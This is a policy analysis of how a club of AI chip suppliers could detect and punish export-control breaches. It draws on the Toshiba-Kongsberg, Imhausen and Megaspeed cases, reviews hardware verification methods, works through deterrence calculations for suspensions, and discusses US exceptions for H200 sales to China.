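A club can punish only the breaches it discovers, and the right penalty depends on who was responsible. A firm may evade the rules without its government's knowledge, its government may know and do nothing, or the government may break the rules itself. All three have happened in the supplier regimes. These regimes had no inspectors, so they learned of breaches from informants, intelligence services, or the offenders themselves.

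### Three kinds of breach

In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the electronic controls. COCOM's rules banned such sales, so the exporters told their governments that the machines were simpler models. Smoother propellers make submarines harder to hear, though Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

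Someone who had worked on the deal at a Japanese trading company reported it to COCOM in 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned the companies and accepted their denials. The affair became public only in 1987, after the United States had pressed both governments with more evidence.

A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, over a deal worth about $17 million. The American penalties were much heavier. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred both parent companies from US government contracts for the same period. Japan raised its maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more licensing staff. Norway passed a new export control law and closed the trading arm. Norwegian police also found that firms in several other COCOM countries had made similar sales, but Congress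 punished only Toshiba and Kongsberg.

West Germany is a clearer example of a government that tolerated evasion. In the 1980s the German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. German intelligence had warned the government about the plant for years. When American officials publicly accused the company around the start of 1989, the government at first denied having evidence. It reversed its position within weeks. A court later sent the company's head to prison, and Germany tightened its export laws.

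Russia openly broke the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule, which barred members from selling enriched uranium to India. In 2000 it agreed to supply fuel for India's two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, citing an exception for preventing radiation accidents. Nearly all the members at a meeting that December considered the sale inconsistent with Russia's commitments, but Russia delivered the fuel in 2001. It later declined to send more because of the group's rules, then used the same exception again in 2006. International inspectors were monitoring the Tarapur reactors, so there was little danger that India would use this fuel in bombs. The episode still weakened the rule, because the other members had shown that they would do nothing but object.

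A compute club should punish firms for their own evasion of the rules and states for evasion by their governments. It is harder to judge whether a government has tolerated a firm's evasion, and the American rule of November 2026 leaves "tolerance" undefined. A deadline would make tolerance easier to prove. For example, a government would count as tolerating diversion if it had received specific evidence of it and hadn't opened an investigation within six months. Officials could meet that deadline with an investigation that achieved nothing, so the club would also need to see what the investigators had done.

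### AI chip diversion and the Megaspeed case

Estimates of how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The trade data that pointed to $3 billion of chips passing through Malaysia covers only one route. Court cases give a lower limit. The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations, accused of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

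The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. If a quarter of them did, that would equal the Malaysian estimate.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. After that month's inspection in Singapore, the Department of Justice took over the criminal case. On 8 December 2026 it charged a Chinese executive with financing server purchases for Megaspeed and helping to send the servers to China. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that one of the alleged recipients has ties to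 the Chinese military. No court has yet tested these allegations, and Megaspeed has described its business as legitimate and lawful.

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations. They warned her for giving inaccurate information, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The police are still investigating the company and six other people. By the six-month test, Singapore did not tolerate evasion, because it had opened an investigation.

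The United States might have more trouble passing the same test. House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department whether anyone halted its inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Department of Justice has not alleged any wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. A club's inspectors would need to be able to examine disputes like this in every member state, including the most powerful one.

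The case also shows how slow detection can be. More than two years passed between the start of the American investigation and the first charges that named Megaspeed's orders. A chip can lose much of its value in that time, so even a successful prosecution may come after the buyer has had most of the benefit.

### What inspectors can verify

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. The following matter most to a club.

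| What the club wants to know | Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the chips where the records place them? | Inspectors visit | Usable now | Visits take many staff and can't be continuous |
| Is there a large undeclared data centre? | Electricity and heat readings | Usable now, roughly | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Who owns each chip? | A register of unique identifiers | Near-term | Someone has to keep the entries honest |
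| Is a chip still in the right country? | Timing its replies to nearby servers | Near-term | The chip must be switched on and connected |
| Who is renting the chips? | Identity checks by cloud companies | Near-term | A customer can use several companies |
| How much computing did a training run use? | Secure counters on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Did the developer train the model as it claimed? | Cryptographic records of training | Needs research | The methods are new and costly to check |
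| Can the club switch off a diverted chip? | Electronic licences that expire | Needs research | Importing states would object |

Location checks rely on the speed of light, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A server in Singapore sends a request that only one particular chip can answer. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 30 milliseconds. A late reply gives inspectors a reason to visit, but it doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because ordinary network delays can also cause it. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has suitable security hardware.

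The US House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Nvidia has deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, though Huang concedes in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only in data centres whose operators weren't trying to fool it. Even at that accuracy, most of its alarms would be false if training runs were rare. If 20 of a data centre's 1,000 jobs were training runs, and the software were right 95 percent of the time about training runs and other jobs alike, it would correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 others. The club could use it to decide which records to ask for, but not to prove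 a breach.

The H100 also has counters that record how much arithmetic it does. Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. A secure version would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread to enough of the world's chips. A programme that started in April 2026 would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. The club's lead over Huawei is reasonably safe only until about 2030, so the club can't wait for these chips before it opens.

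Developers are also learning to split training across distant sites, which makes it harder to detect. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers across several continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this will work for frontier models, which are far larger.

No chip can be completely secure against a government that owns it and has a good laboratory, but Ansari argues that it doesn't need to be. Altering thousands of chips one by one would cost even a powerful state too much, so the more serious danger is a back door added at the factory. Protection against companies has to make cheating cost more than compliance, while protection against governments has to make tampering leave traces that inspectors can find later, as in international nuclear inspections. This would suit a club, which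 needs evidence before it can impose a penalty.

For now, a club could verify the number and location of chips fairly well, and the identity of those renting them moderately well. To check whether a developer ran its safety tests properly, the club would depend on auditors, company records and employees willing to report their employers. The Toshiba case came to light through such a report, so the club should protect informants and perhaps pay them.

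### How long a suspension must last

Suppose a state gains G from a breach, the club has a chance p of detecting it, and a suspended state loses L a year for T years. The breach doesn't pay if

p × L × T ≥ G

If a member gains 6 from a breach, has a 30 percent chance of being caught, and loses 8 for each year it is suspended, then each year of suspension carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The suspension must last at least 6 ÷ 2.4 = 2.5 years to offset the gain.

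The same answer holds if the state gains 6 every year until the club catches it. With a 30 percent chance of detection each year, it would cheat for an average of 3.3 years and gain 20 in total. It would also lose 20 in a 2.5-year suspension, at 8 a year.

A suspended state's yearly loss depends on the outside supply, q. In the ten-state example, a suspended state can stop following the rules, so it loses as much as a state that leaves. That loss is 8 a year at q = 0.2 and 2 a year at q = 0.5.

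| Outside supply, q | Yearly loss | Suspension needed at 30% detection | At 60% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 0 | No length is enough | No length is enough |

A club can therefore be attractive enough to keep its members but too weak to deter them from cheating. At q = 0.5 every state prefers to stay, but deterring a member that expects to get away with a breach 70% of the time would take a ten-year suspension. Few governments would believe such a threat, and most would leave office before the suspension ended.

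Better detection is often less burdensome than longer suspensions. If 1 percent of a country's chips are missing, inspectors who check 36 at random have a 30 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing. Checking 92 raises the chance to 60 percent, so the club can deter the breach with a suspension half as long. More visits won't help as much to detect a secret training run on chips that are all in the right place.

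The true figures are worse than the table suggests, for several reasons. A suspended state keeps the chips it already has, so its losses start small. If they were 2 in the first year, 4 in the second, 6 in the third and 8 in the fourth, they would take four years to reach the total of 20 that the club needs. A government that thinks only two years ahead would count a loss of at most 16, which at a 30 percent chance of detection deters a gain of only 4.8. The club would have to raise the chance of detection to 37.5 percent to deter such a government.

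Inspectors will also make mistakes. If an innocent state has a 5 percent chance of being wrongly suspended, breaking the rules raises its chance of suspension by only 25 percentage points, so the suspension has to last three years instead of 2.5 to deter a breach. Each innocent member also loses an average of 1.2 from wrongful suspensions, which a state at q = 0.2 could tolerate but one at q = 0.5 might not.

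A company that could make $10 million in profit from smuggling, with a 30 percent chance of being caught, will be deterred only if it expects to lose at least $33 million when caught. Toshiba Machine's fine in Japan was far too small to deter anyone, even if detection had been certain. The calculation should also use the chance of being punished rather than the chance of being caught. Scribner notes that the Department of Justice describes two of the three defendants in its latest chip case as fugitives, so long prison terms may not deter smugglers who can stay abroad.

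### A ladder of penalties

Under the condition, suspensions are shorter for breaches that gain a state less or that inspectors find more easily. The gains and detection chances below are invented, and the suspension lengths are based on a suspended state losing 8 a year.

| Breach | State's gain | Chance of detection | Shortest suspension of deliveries | What else the state must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
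| A firm diverts chips and its government investigates | 0 | – | None; the firm loses its supply | Share the findings |
| A state leaves a data centre off its chip register | 1 | 50% | 3 months | Open the site to inspectors |
| A government ignores evidence of diversion | 3 | 50% | 9 months | Prosecute or recover the chips |
| A government hides a large training run | 6 | 30% | 2.5 years | Hand over the records and accept more inspections |
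| A government sends chips to a barred state | 6 | 20% | 3.75 years | The same, and help trace the chips |

Penalties should rise in steps so that a state always has more to lose. If the penalty for a missing register entry were expulsion, a state facing it would have no reason to avoid worse breaches. The penalty should also rise for a second offence, because the first was too small to deter the state. The club should publish the scale in advance, because a company can't weigh a penalty of unknown size against a contract whose value it knows. On 20 November 2026 Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres in other countries, but EconoTimes reports that he gave no details and had not briefed his officials.

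The founding rules would settle who votes on these penalties, but the suppliers would have to carry them out. In the ten-state example, one state's compliance is worth 2 a year to each of the others. Suppose a supplier stops deliveries for 2.5 years and the offender then starts complying again. If the lost sales cost the supplier 1 a year, it has lost 2.5 and recovers that in 15 months. If they cost it 8 a year, it has lost 20 and needs ten years to recover. The offender can make the same calculation, and in the second case it will expect the supplier to give in.

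Congress faced this problem in 1987, when the Senate voted to ban all of Toshiba's products for at least two years. American manufacturers that used Toshiba's components lobbied against the ban, and the final law kept only the sanctions that cost Americans least, leaving most of Toshiba's products on sale.

A compute club can choose its penalties on the same principle. The other members lose nothing by suspending the offender's vote or no longer sending it confidential warnings. While demand for chips exceeds supply, they can also sell the offender's share to states waiting for chips, and those states will support the penalty because they benefit from it. They would also benefit from a false accusation, so they shouldn't provide the inspectors.

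Some penalties will still cost one supplier more than the other members. If Japan had to stop servicing tools in one of its largest markets, the others could share the loss through a common fund. They would have to pay into it beforehand, because a promise to compensate Japan later would be as doubtful as the threat to impose the penalty.

### The leader's own exceptions

The United States has asked its partners to limit what they sell to China, but in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than American rules had previously allowed, if the government received 25 percent of the sales. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump had first demanded 50 percent and that Huang had suggested 15 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). A similar deal earlier in 2025 for a weaker chip, the H20,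 had set the government's share at 15 percent.

A January 2026 rule replaced the near-automatic refusal of licences with case-by-case review. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), exporters had to show that the sales wouldn't reduce supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Nvidia paid the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

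Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration argued the chips were generations behind the latest technology. Huang said Trump also saw the sales as an opportunity for the United States. Huang himself argues that the country benefits when the world builds its AI on American technology. The case for the sales has some merit, because every H200 that a Chinese company buys is an order that Huawei doesn't get, and selling older chips leaves the United States with a lead.

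The scale of the approved sales weakens the argument. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of them were H200s. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the H200s alone would have equalled about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026. They also come with the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei lacks. The US government lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies.

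The most important criticism for a club is that the policy asks more of partners than of the United States. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security summed it up as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington" in an article on Pax Silica published by the think tank CEPA. The Netherlands and Japan were under pressure to give up income from servicing machines in China while Washington was collecting a fee on chips. A Dutch minister who agreed to further controls would have to explain why ASML should lose Chinese customers while Nvidia gained them.

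Few of the approved chips reached China at first. In July, the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports had been minimal (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was also restricting imports. In August, it admitted a limited number of the chips case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

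Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, nearly as much as the estimate for all the chips smuggled through Malaysia. But in mid-November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large imports. The exception has therefore given China fewer chips than its critics feared, but mainly because of Beijing's decision, and partners can still see what Washington was willing to approve.

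### What could bind a leader

An exception like this one is public, so better inspectors wouldn't prevent it. The club has to lower what the leader gains from exceptions or raise what the leader loses from them.

American law could do some of this. The AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify Congress before allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, and would let Congress block the sales, much as it can with arms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, including a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The White House opposed the bill. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed the view that it would handicap the president in dealing with China, ArcaMax reports.

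The comparison with arms sales isn't entirely encouraging, because Congress has never stopped a sale by voting to disapprove it. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A law requiring Congress to approve each large exception in advance would bind a president much more tightly, but it would also slow sales that everyone considered harmless.

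A club could require every member to report its AI chip export licences to the others within a month. America's partners learned how many chips Washington had approved for China because the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in export control law to publish the licence records on 19 November, almost six months after the last approvals in them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Members' records also need to distinguish approvals from deliveries, since the American entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

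The club could also collect the 25 percent fee and put it into a common fund for inspectors, so that the fee would no longer give the American government a reason to approve more sales. If the fee applied to the whole $2.4 billion, it came to about $600 million in one quarter. Nvidia would still have a reason to ask for more sales, since Huang estimates that the Chinese market it has lost is worth about $100 billion a year.

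A better solution might be to turn the exception into a rule. If older chips are safe to sell, the club could let every member sell chips that are at least two generations old, up to a common yearly limit for each buying country. Dutch and Japanese companies could have a similar allowance for older tools. The United States could then make the sales it wanted without special treatment, and the members would have debated the danger before anyone signed a contract.

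When a member makes an exception outside such a rule, its partners need a response that doesn't hurt them. The club could release them from the same restriction. If the United States sold $2 billion of barred chips to China, the Netherlands and Japan could together sell $2 billion of barred goods there too. This threat is believable because the partners would make money by carrying it out. It is also dangerous, because a chipmaking machine keeps producing chips for many years after an H200 is out of date. The club should therefore limit the release to servicing and older tools, even though that makes it a weaker deterrent.
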